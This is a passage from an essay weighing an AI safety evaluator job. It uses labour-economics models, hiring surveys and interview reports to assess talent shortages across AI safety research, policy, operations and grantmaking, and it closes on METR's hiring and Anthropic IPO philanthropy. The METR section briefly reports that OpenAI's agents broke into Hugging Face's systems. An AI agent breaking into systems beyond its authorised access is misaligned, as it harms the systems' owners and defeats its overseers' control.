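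You can expose all three problems by asking what would change if the role produced twice as much. Suppose the evaluator built twelve tests a year instead of six. The extra tests could matter a great deal if companies would run all twelve before each release and hold back a model that did badly on any of them. If the extra tests would only make the report longer, then something other than tests is scarce.

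Existing work can be valuable even if doubling it would barely lower the risk. A building with a smoke alarm in every room gains little from twice as many alarms, but removing the ones it has would make it less safe. An engineer thinking of leaving a role should therefore ask what would change if it produced half as much.

### Are these chains only guesswork?

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that probabilities of AI causing extinction sound scientific but have no data behind them. *Is it so much to ask* points to evidence that predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus become less accurate as the time they cover gets longer. The 0.21% estimate in the evaluator example has the same weakness and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement. It is the product of guesses for five links. If every guess were at the bottom of its range, the product would be about 0.0007%,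 and if every guess were at the top, it would be 3.5%, about 5,000 times as high.

A different objection is that some of the most valuable research had no foreseeable use when it was done. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers based new codes on it. A number theorist who applied the chain test in 1900 could not have named a user and might have given up.

This is a good reason to apply the test loosely to basic research. A researcher with a new theory of how AI models represent goals may not know who will use it, but can usually say what kind of result would matter and what it would newly allow someone to do. But the hope of an unforeseen use applies to almost any serious research, so it gives little reason to choose one project over another. It is also a weaker argument if the danger is close, since number theory took a very long time to become useful.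 And it hardly applies to the evaluator, whose tests exist to inform a particular decision.

Someone who takes the job without writing down a chain relies on the same guesses without noticing them. Writing them down shows which one matters most. The engineer's chance of finishing the test ranges from 50% to 90%, so even a perfect estimate would change the result by less than a factor of two. The chance that managers act on a warning they believe ranges from 3% to 60%, a factor of 20. The engineer can investigate it by asking the evaluator what happened after its past warnings. If companies accepted 15 of them as correct but changed no release, a standard rule for short records, which adds one success and one failure to the count, would give a probability of 1 in 17, or about 6%. Replacing the original 30% with 6% would cut the job's estimated value by four-fifths.

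## What evidence shows that a shortage is real?

Even if the evaluator's warnings change releases, the engineer still has to find out whether the evaluator has trouble hiring engineers. Economists studied this kind of question in the 1950s, when American employers complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked whether there was a shortage and in what sense there could be one.

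### What economists mean by a labour shortage

In a textbook market, a shortage cures itself. Employers who can't fill their posts raise pay, more people apply, some employers give up, and the vacancies close. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could last anyway: demand for engineers may keep growing before pay can catch up. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics for many connected markets. For a single market, it reduces to two equations:

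dp/dt = kX

dX/dt = e − k(a + b)X

Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts. Growing demand adds *e* posts a year, and *k* measures how fast pay responds to unfilled posts. Each one-unit rise in pay attracts *a* extra workers and leads employers to cut *b* posts. The shortage stops growing when *X* = *e*/(*k*(*a* + *b*)).

When demand for workers keeps growing and employers raise pay only gradually, a lasting shortage should show up as rising pay. Suppose demand adds 100 posts a year, each £1,000 on annual pay closes 20 vacancies, and employers raise annual pay by £50 a year for each vacancy. The shortage settles at 100 unfilled posts, and pay rises by £5,000 every year. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 50 posts, but pay would still rise by £5,000 a year. In Arrow's model, a shortage also spreads to neighbouring markets, so a nonprofit that hasn't grown can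 run short of engineers because AI companies are hiring the same people.

Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, define a shortage as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions. Failing to fill a job at half the going rate is therefore not evidence of a shortage. They studied four occupations with reported shortages, including pharmacists and home care workers, and found no shortage at the time in any of them, perhaps largely because the US had just been through a deep recession.

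Arrow and Capron also described a "social demand shortage", in which the market provides fewer workers than society would like. Much of the talk about shortages in existential-risk work is about this kind. The world might be far safer with ten times as many people working on pandemic prevention, but if nobody pays for the jobs, a newly trained specialist has nowhere to work. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes five meanings of a shortage of scientists and finds that only unmet market demand tends to correct itself. It warns against training more scientists without also creating jobs for them.

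### Shortages that employers make themselves

Peter Cappelli, a management professor, thinks employers cause much of their own difficulty hiring. In SHRM's *The Skills Gap Is a Myth*, written for human resources managers, he argues that companies have cut training and say they can't afford higher pay or better recruiting, yet don't understand why hiring is hard. He cites surveys suggesting that more than 90% of openings are for people with experience. Companies therefore hire experienced staff from each other, and each hire leaves a vacancy at another company.

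Employers can also ask for too much. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* describes research attributing up to a quarter of the rise in employers' skill requirements around the Great Recession to higher unemployment. Employers had plenty of applicants, so they could be choosier.

A job can attract hundreds of applicants despite a real shortage of suitable people, and an employer's own requirements can create that shortage. Suppose an AI safety institute gets 300 applications for a research lead. One applicant in 20 can set a research agenda, one in five understands the safety problem, and one in four can start without supervision. If these traits are independent, the institute can expect 0.75 suitable applicants on average, and it has a 47% chance of finding none. If it could supervise the new hire for six months and drop the last requirement, it could expect three suitable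 applicants, and the chance of finding none would fall to about 5%.

Whether this institute has a shortage of research leads therefore depends on whether it could really spare the supervision. Cappelli's argument, like Nick's comparison with technology companies, applies better to large companies than to a team of ten.

### What leaders said their staff were worth

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by asking leaders of effective altruist organisations to put a monetary value on their staff. It surveyed them mostly at forums in Oakland, California, and published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The respondents came from about 20 organisations, including Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 80,000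 Hours itself. Some worked on global poverty or animal welfare, not existential risk.

The 2018 survey asked leaders how much money they would need today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. The 2017 version instead asked them to imagine that the person had not been available to hire for a further three years.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
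|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 38 | 37 |
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5–19 million | $0.38–20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000–1 million | $60,000–3.2 million |

Only 23 to 27 people answered each of these questions, and the wording changed from one year to the next. The median for senior hires tripled in a year while the mean fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, so the rise in the median is poor evidence of a worsening shortage. The 2017 survey also asked how much more good organisations could do if their funding or their quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants, which is a much milder preference for people over money.

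The same leaders also listed the skills they would need over the next five years, and these lists make the large sums harder to interpret. Web developers were among the typical junior hires, but nobody chose web development as something the community as a whole needed, while 21 people chose operations. A leader might have given up a lot of money to keep their current developer without wanting another one. For government and policy experts, 23 people said the community needed more of them but only seven said their own organisation did, which looks a lot like a social demand shortage.

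Respondents also said how long they would wait to get two equally good people instead of one now, and the median was two years. A few said they placed little value on the second person because they didn't need two people with the same skills.

### If hires were worth so much, why was hiring slow?

Critics noticed that these organisations were growing gradually and turning away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in a 2018 forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, which estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people in the past year. It explained that the survey asked about people whom employers had already found, trained and learned to trust. Employers would still have to do all of this for a new applicant, who might not work out. The organisations had under 30 staff each and could take on only a few new people at a time.

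In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gave a fuller reply, with four explanations for the high figures. These explanations have very different consequences for an applicant.

The figures may be wrong. Most leaders seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and losing a colleague is much easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it would do with the money. Leaders may also have forgotten that when someone leaves, their manager gains time. Some figures could be too low because leaders overlooked that a junior hire may grow into a manager, but 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably pushing the figures up.

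Or hires may differ greatly in how much they add. Suppose managing any new person uses time worth $100,000 a year. Someone who produces $150,000 then adds $50,000, someone who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and someone who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much. One hire could also add a large amount in absolute terms. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year. A person who made its recommendations 1% better would add $3 million over three years, before costs, which happens to match the 2018 median for senior hires.

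A third possibility is that some organisations could raise money easily. An employer with little use for another donation will want a huge one in exchange for losing a hire, even if the hire adds only a moderate amount. Keeping a hire also saves the employer another hiring round. If a round takes a month of senior time worth $100,000, a recent hire is worth $100,000 more to the employer than an equally good stranger.

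Of these explanations, only large differences between people give an outsider a reason to apply, and only if that outsider might be among the best. Easy fundraising is a reason to donate elsewhere, and high hiring costs are mainly a reason for good staff to stay where they are.

In the discussion of the 2018 post, a defender of the survey offered a simple model of why an organisation might hire rarely even though each hire is valuable. The organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. One more hire would add $1 million of value, but this would raise the organisation's output by only 10%, and its senior managers may have something better to do with their time.

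A critic who had recruited for a different organisation replied that the model undermines the figure it was meant to defend. If managers give up other work to hire and supervise someone, the new employee adds $1 million minus the value of that work. If that work would have been worth $950,000, the new employee adds $50,000, and would have done more good by earning to give if able to donate $100,000.

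The defender answered that leaders had probably already allowed for day-to-day management in their survey answers, so an applicant should subtract only the time spent hiring. If hiring takes a month of senior time, and a senior month is worth five junior months, subtracting it removes 5/36, or 14%, of a junior hire's value over three years. The 2018 junior median would fall from $450,000 to about $390,000. He also pointed out that if we subtract the value of every alternative use of time, only the best action has a positive value.

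The model explains why hiring can be slow when staff are valuable. But the critic was right about what an applicant should count, and nobody knows how many leaders allowed for management in the couple of minutes they spent answering. A commenter on the forum version of *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* also pointed out that if the person can't work for "anyone" for three years, the answer might include good they would have done elsewhere. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on the numbers when making career decisions, and that advice still seems right.

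Another commenter on the 2018 post distinguished senior roles from junior ones. Organisations would take almost everyone who met the very high bar for senior roles, but they had more good candidates for junior roles than managers could supervise. *Talent constrained* described the senior roles fairly well and the junior roles badly. According to *The career and the community* (2019), the phrase particularly misled recent graduates, who had not yet built up skills on the job.

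### Signals an outsider can check

An engineer can look at what one employer has done, but can't ask 37 leaders to put a monetary value on their staff. None of the available evidence is conclusive.

Barnow and colleagues consider a rise in the number and duration of vacancies the best sign of a shortage. But an organisation can have vacancies without a shortage. If it fills six posts a year and takes four months over each, it will have two vacancies on average. It may also leave an advert up to collect names for later. And an employer that badly needs someone may advertise nothing because it has no time to run a hiring round. It is more useful to compare how long a post has been open with how long similar posts usually stay open.

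A failed hiring round is better evidence of a shortage than an open advert, because the employer paid for the search and still preferred to leave the post empty. If hiring rounds fail 60% of the time when there is a real shortage and 20% of the time otherwise, someone who began by thinking a shortage 25% likely should move to 50% after one failure and 75% after two. This assumes the failures are independent, which they may not be if the employer used the same unrealistic job description twice. A round may also fail because the employer is bad at recognising ability. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, its staff couldn't judge most candidates well until about two months into an in-person trial, even after a long application process.

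If an employer has raised pay and still can't hire, that is good evidence of a shortage. Flat pay is weaker evidence against a shortage at a nonprofit than at a company, because universities cap salaries and charities worry about fairness and donors' opinions. One leader in the 2017 survey guessed that paying 50% more would increase hiring by only about 10%, and another said that suitable people "just don't really exist".

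It helps to look at what else the employer has tried. Barnow and colleagues list many options, such as training people, lowering the minimum qualifications, paying staff for referrals and reorganising the work so that it needs fewer of the scarce people. They don't expect an employer to try everything, but one that has complained of a shortage for two years and tried nothing probably isn't very short of staff, unless it has too few managers to try anything. Rising requirements usually suggest that applicants are plentiful, but US pharmacists and physiotherapists moved towards requiring doctorates while their labour markets were persistently tight.

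**Work left undone** comes closest to showing what the engineer wants to know, which is what one more person would make possible. If the evaluator turned down two companies' requests for tests because it had nobody to build them, another engineer would probably have added two tests. But every organisation leaves work undone, mostly because it matters less than other work, and sometimes because it needs something an engineer can't supply, such as access to a model. The engineer should ask for a specific example, with a date and somebody who wanted the work done.

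A large **gap between the first and second candidates** suggests that suitable people are rare, even in a crowded field. If a trait follows a bell curve among 100 people, the top two differ by about as much as the 36th and the 50th. Employers tend to judge this gap poorly, because after a year they are comparing a trained colleague with a stranger they once interviewed. Their response when a first choice turned them down is better evidence. If they hired the runner-up the same week, the gap was probably small. How much good the runner-up would have done is a separate question, and it matters a great deal to the hire's counterfactual impact.

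**Funders' statements** are useful evidence because a funder sees many organisations and knows which plans failed for lack of people. If a funder says it would pay for a biosecurity team but can't find anyone to lead one, money is probably not the obstacle. But such a statement doesn't commit the funder to spending anything. The 2018 survey has a similar weakness. It asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy *should* pay to add someone able to get a technical AI safety job at one of three leading organisations. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, but the respondents would not have been spending their own money. A funder's open call for proposals is better evidence, and a grant with an unfilled post in its budget is better still.

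### Who gains from reporting a shortage?

Employers gain when more people apply, and applicants bear most of the burden of the extra applications. In 2011, 74% of firms in a survey sponsored by a US manufacturing trade association said a lack of skilled production workers was seriously hurting their ability to expand or become more productive. Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver then ran a more rigorous survey, in which only 16% of respondents, mostly plant managers, called a lack of skilled workers a major obstacle to financial success. Part of the gap reflects the different wording of the questions, but pay for these workers hadn't been rising either. INET's *How and Why Government, Universities, and Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages* accuses organizations that claimed to speak for American scientists of working to weaken scientists' bargaining power. That is one critic's view of their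 motives, but the "seller's market" for scientists that forecasters predicted in the 1980s never came, and unemployment among new technical PhDs rose.

Career advisers have an interest too, because their job is to help people change careers. 80,000 Hours designed the two surveys, supplied three of the respondents each year, and invited readers of the results to get advice about jobs at the organisations. It also published the weaknesses of its figures and told people not to rely on them. Those warnings deserve extra trust because they went against its interest. For the same reason, an employer who tells the engineer "we have enough people like you" is more believable than one who says it needs more.

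Few organisations publish how many people applied, how many they would have been happy to hire, or how their searches ended. Surveys are a poor substitute for this information. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked again how valuable hires were, and got answers from 25 people at the forum but only seven from a wider group of organisations. Rejected applicants are more willing to publish their experiences, but they rarely know who got the job.

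### What to ask

The engineer can get better evidence from three or four conversations. Questions about past events work best, because people may answer yes to "Do you need more engineers?" just to be polite. Former employees are worth finding because they no longer need to attract applicants, though someone who left angry may exaggerate in the other direction.

| Whom to ask | Question | Answer that would count against the role |
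|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | "How many times have you tried to fill this kind of role in the past two years, and how did each attempt end?" | They filled it quickly each time and had several finalists they would have been happy to hire. |
| Hiring manager | "What have you changed to make the role easier to fill?" | They had the money and time to change the pay, requirements or training, and changed nothing. |
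| Hiring manager | "When your first choice last turned you down, what did you do?" | They hired the runner-up within days and are just as pleased with them. |
| Hiring manager | "What work did you drop or delay in the past year because you had nobody in this role?" | They can't name any, or the work was really waiting for money, a manager or access to a model. |
| Funder | "Which grants did you refuse or shrink in the past year because the applicant couldn't find someone to do this job?" | There were none, and the usual reason for refusal was a weak plan. |
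| Recent leaver | "What happened to your work in the three months after you left?" | Colleagues absorbed it easily, or it stopped and nobody outside the team noticed. |
| Recent leaver | "What did you spend most of your time waiting for?" | They waited for decisions or supervision, which another person in the same role would also have to wait for. |

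## What does AI safety lack most in late 2026?

Those questions test a single employer, but the engineer needs a picture of the whole field to decide which employers to approach. The scarcest people in AI safety seem to be those with the experience to direct other people's work, such as senior researchers, heads of operations and grantmakers. Most sources support this, but they are based on interviews, informal surveys and forum posts. Nobody seems to have published a count of vacancies or failed hiring rounds across the field.

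MATS Research used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations for its 23 interviews. They included funders, think tanks, AI companies and government bodies, but only a few of the interviews dealt with governance. John Teichman conducted every interview and wrote the report, so the findings depend a good deal on one person's reading of the answers. MATS, a training organisation, also wanted to learn how to prepare people better for these jobs, so employers would tend to tell it about problems that training could solve.

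80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025. Conor Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that they had trouble hiring good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The write-up, a short newsletter for job hunters, doesn't include the wording of the questions or the number of leaders who gave each answer, so only a few may have reported any one of these shortages.

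*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest source. In late April 2026 its author gathered every document from roughly the past three years that dealt with hiring in the field, and added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. The author had been involved in AI safety for only four months, but asked more experienced people for comments and listed gaps in the published evidence, including the lack of a good estimate of how many people work in the field in 2026. The author also warns that a few people and organisations wrote most of the material reviewed. The section on research relies heavily on MATS, and the section on grantmaking relies heavily on staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). When the review and MATS agree about senior researchers, the engineer is partly counting the same source twice.

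### Technical research

In a research fellowship, a newcomer does a project under a mentor, often for about three months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If every programme did as well, and each senior researcher could supervise four newcomers, one year's graduates would need 400 to 500 additional supervisors. According to the review, other programmes probably don't match MATS. But even if only half the graduates went on to work in AI safety, they would need 250 to 310 additional supervisors.

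MATS Research sorts the people employers want into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Connectors create new lines of research. Amplifiers manage projects, help researchers work together and turn technical results into action, often in government. On a team trying to detect deception in AI models, an Iterator might test twenty variants of a known method in a month. A Connector might work out why all methods of that kind fail and propose measuring something else, and an Amplifier might get the finished method into a regulator's guidance.

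Employers currently want Iterators most. Many juniors are still waiting for jobs, even though most fellowships teach people to run experiments, because employers want Iterators who can already choose the next experiment themselves. MATS calls this ability research taste and considers it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

Independence is also hard to recognise. Employers told MATS that a three-month project often can't separate an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials for this reason, while others wanted four-week trials so that they could screen four or five times as many people. Employers learn little from ordinary academic references because every professor praises every student. Part of the shortage may therefore be that employers can't identify all the independent researchers already in the field.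 An applicant can help employers recognise their independence by working with a researcher whose judgement those employers already trust.

The interviews also suggest that automation will raise the level of skill that employers require. Senior engineers get more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Demand for Amplifiers is already growing, and most of the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of an Iterator's daily work.

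These are employers' guesses about a technology that has repeatedly advanced faster than forecast, and the interviews are a year old. When a reader of the report asked how well MATS's 2024 predictions had held up, Teichman answered that MATS hadn't checked formally, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was moving towards Connectors. The reader also worried that people might prepare for Connector and Amplifier jobs that never appear. That worry seems justified for Connectors, because Teichman said that a single Connector typically founds an organisation and everyone else iterates. Connectors could therefore become far more valuable without many employers advertising for one.

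Not every employer lacks supervisors. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get internal approval to hire them. The AI companies also have a separate kind of safety job, in which engineers apply safety research to the models customers use and try not to make those models worse at anything else. This work requires years of industry experience, which our engineer has, but the companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

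Security may suit the engineer better. AI companies need people who can stop thieves from copying their models, and regulators need some of the same knowledge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required information security skills, while very few programmes train people for such work. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and the review leaves open how long the demand will last now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are so capable at security work. Still, Christiano's estimate that the companies need many months to fix their security also suggests that these skills are needed.

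### Policy and governance

Complaints about shortages are most common in policy, where the evidence is weakest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Its most thorough source dates from 2023, before most of the current laws and institutions existed. Newer, unpublished data suggest a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy.

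MATS Research heard something similar in its few governance interviews. Many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a regulation comes about. They also need to build relationships with people who disagree with them and to accept partial wins. Employers thought that people learn most of this by working inside government and that isolated policy projects are a poor substitute.

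According to Barnes, the leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for making a difference. This seems to conflict with the call for experienced operators, but the two probably refer to different jobs. A year in a legislator's office can teach somebody how a bill moves through committee, but it won't give them the standing to persuade a committee chair to take one up. That standing is closer to what Todd called political capital.

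Fewer people can apply for government posts that require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and the work is mostly in Washington for the United States and in Brussels for the EU. This may be why the 80,000 Hours list includes European citizens who know AI. A French civil servant who spends a year learning about AI could fill a post that a better qualified American can't apply for.

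The review counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and includes a guess that several hundred people complete one each year. At least a few of the programmes left places unfilled, although most had plenty of applicants. Suitable people may be rare, or the programmes may set the bar too high, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the rejected applications. The sources also don't show how many funded governance posts are empty, so this may still be a social demand shortage, as it seemed to be in 2018. Someone considering this path should look for an employer with a funded post before relying on the general complaint that people are scarce.

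### Operations and field-building

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, hiring and the other work that keeps an organisation running. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* separates jobs that organisations can usually fill from outside the field, such as finance and law, from jobs for which they want someone who already knows the field, such as programme management. Senior posts are the hardest to fill because employers want a head of operations who is both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but they mostly meet people with only one of these qualities.

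The evidence for a shortage of senior operators is probably the strongest after that for senior researchers. The 80,000 Hours respondents named chiefs of staff, who coordinate an organisation's work on behalf of its head, and Kairos and Constellation have also complained about a lack of generalists. These sources overlap less than the sources on researchers do.

The evidence on junior posts is only anecdotal. Many openings reportedly attract hundreds of applicants but almost none who meet the employer's expectations, though some employers may be asking for too much. Generalists also have few places to acquire what employers want. Researchers learn about the field and show their commitment through fellowships, but most fellowships select for research skill, so a generalist's best route to a first job seems to be knowing somebody.

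The sharpest disagreement is over field-building, which here includes running fellowships, giving career advice and advising donors. The review says there are "close to no pools" of experienced candidates outside AI safety. It argues that even a junior field-builder needs a deep understanding of existential risk, a wide network in the field and sound views on strategy, none of which people can pick up from a reading group.

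One reader found this astounding. The environmental movement has built its field for generations. The Sierra Club, for example, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every US state and around four million members. Labour, religious, health and voter registration movements also have decades of experience, and the reader put the number of people doing such work in the tens of thousands. The reader added that if AI safety organisations prefer people they already know, they shouldn't explain it by saying that nobody else exists. The review's author had already conceded to another reader that experienced field-builders exist, but thinks they are hard to find because no professional community brings them together and their job titles rarely mention field-building.

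The critic has the stronger argument. An employer who wanted an experienced organiser could call the Sierra Club's former chapter directors next week. How well such a person would do depends on the job. Somebody who has run forty local chapters could probably run a network of university groups after a few months of learning about AI, but would need longer to learn how to advise a donor on which of two research agendas deserves money. An employer could test this by pairing an experienced organiser with a colleague who knows the field. The review mentions no employer that has tried this and failed, and until some have tried and failed, the shortage of field-builders looks at least partly self-inflicted.

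Pay may also contribute to the shortage of field-builders. Students who run AI safety groups at universities are obvious candidates for these jobs, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay more. An employer that has never offered a field-builder a researcher's salary doesn't yet know how scarce field-builders are.

### Grantmaking

A grantmaker finds projects for a foundation to fund, judges the proposals and decides or recommends how much to give. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites rough estimates from Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people do this for AI safety worldwide and that together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people gave out $450 million a year, each would be responsible for an average of $10 million.

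Hazell says the teams are so short of time that promising projects go unfunded. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, says that when the foundation isn't doing something people wish it would, it's probably because nobody has had time to think about it. The foundation has also struggled to find good candidates. These statements are fairly good evidence because they come from people close to the hiring and describe work left undone. But capacity is growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Teams growing this fast may not be able to train people any faster, in which case the bottleneck would be experienced grantmakers, much as it is mentors in research.

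Sources disagree about who should apply for grantmaking jobs. 80,000 Hours says people usually become grantmakers after gaining expertise in a field, perhaps by managing a team at an AI company. But Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and Mendel thinks even junior grantmakers can help work out the foundation's strategy.

Critics reply that some of the people who fund AI policy work have barely done any. A governance grantmaker who had also entered the profession early gave the review's author several answers. Moving a senior person into grantmaking takes them away from other work where they are badly needed. Experienced outsiders who don't share the field's aims are often poor choices, so it is usually better to train a committed junior. Advocacy also teaches less than people suppose, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and disagree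 strongly about it.

The point about opportunity cost is good, but the claim about advocacy is harder to accept. Somebody who has spent five years lobbying may not know whether a campaign lowered existential risk, but will know that a proposal to pass a bill in six weeks is unrealistic. That kind of knowledge is useful when judging proposals, and the employers in MATS's interviews said nobody could get it from reading.

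Hiring more grantmakers would not get every kind of project funded. According to the review, Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and concerns about its own position keep it from funding whole groups of projects. Money is still the bottleneck for a team whose work falls into one of those groups, because the team needs a different funder and would gain nothing if Coefficient Giving hired more staff.

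### Leadership

The shortage of leaders is plausible but almost undocumented. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a few organisations have spent a long time looking for a leader. Others may have the same problem without a visible vacancy, because a researcher has taken over out of duty. Leaders surveyed at the Meta Coordination Forum in 2024 expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were answering for effective altruism as a whole.

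The review offers a reason to expect a shortage of leaders. In most companies, the person at the top gets more pay and status than the specialists. In AI safety, someone who could do technical research gains little of either by running an organisation, and takes on more risk and responsibility. Most people enter the field through research programmes, so most potential leaders would have to give up research.

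Whether the field lacks founders is unclear. The author guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most and that perhaps only a few achieve much, but found no solid evidence that founders are scarce. Several incubators support new founders, and the author knows of none that has reported a shortage of good ones. Incubators and funders tend to look for credibility, which most people earn through research, so they screen out someone who has, for example, built and run a hospital department but never published on AI. This filter makes field-builders hard to find, and it may make leaders look rare too.

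### METR and its unfilled posts

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much like the evaluator that the engineer is considering. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but could not find the people. A Chinese retelling of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that METR has 35 people and advertises salaries of up to $503,000.

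METR can point to work it has turned away, which is stronger evidence of a staff shortage than an employer's complaint alone. In Bloomberg's *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, METR's president, Chris Painter, says that the organisation is "having to turn down opportunities" because it lacks staff. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Beth Barnes as saying that METR struggles to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. The work also has users. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help investigate.

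The half-million-dollar salary is more ambiguous evidence that money can't solve the problem. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but AI companies also pay in shares, and METR has none to give. Suppose a researcher at a company earns $400,000 in salary and another $400,000 a year in shares. If METR matches only the salary, it is offering half the going rate. Economists who define a shortage by the prevailing pay would hesitate to call this a shortage, although a nonprofit may have no way to match that pay.

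Some people will take the pay cut. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. A single move proves little about how easily METR can hire. It also helps METR more than it helps the field, which gains only the difference between what Benton does at METR and what he would have done at Anthropic. According to 金融界, Painter hopes that clear regulation would persuade more company staff to follow. If he is right, METR's hiring depends partly on whether politicians pass it.

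METR's general appeal for talent covers several shortages at once, so the engineer still doesn't know whether it needs engineers. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, gave a more specific example: a shortage of people limits how many questions the team can study about the internal reasoning of AI models. That suggests a need for researchers. Someone who builds test software would have to ask METR which of the requests it has refused would have been possible with such software.

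### Money promised and money spent

METR is famous, so its finances don't show that money is plentiful everywhere. An unknown group with an unfashionable proposal may find it much harder to get funding. But many people in the field expect far more money soon, because of Anthropic.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of that wealth may reach charities. The table values each at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

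| Channel | Value at $87.64 a share | Earliest likely payments | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable | The fund already holds the shares, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund |
| Employees' pledges, with the company's matching shares | about $70 billion | Mostly spring 2027 | Many shares will go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on |
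| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The founders may change their minds |

The second row is based on an estimate by *TechCrunch*. Employees' pledges account for roughly $21 billion of it, and the rest would come from the company, which contributes up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

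None of these sums is earmarked for AI safety, and the founders haven't settled whom they will support or when. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, finds that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for a share, and reports that at least one founder will give to a US government savings programme for children. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list. The $40 billion also covers every cause donors might choose.

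Much less money has been paid out so far. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and that this counts as policy spending, not charity. Anthropic has also promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and other local groups. Two larger commitments are $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for placing early-career workers at nonprofits. They may do good, but they aren't aimed at existential risk.

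Most of what AI safety organisations spend today comes from older fortunes, above all from Coefficient Giving. It funds Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant. Since 2014 Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made much of their money from Facebook. They also invested early in Anthropic and have since moved that stake into a nonprofit.

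The value of the pledged money rises and falls with AI share prices. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the price that private investors had last paid. At the listing price a month later, the same pledged shares were worth $112 billion. Each $1 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, more than all the world's AI safety grantmakers give out in a year.

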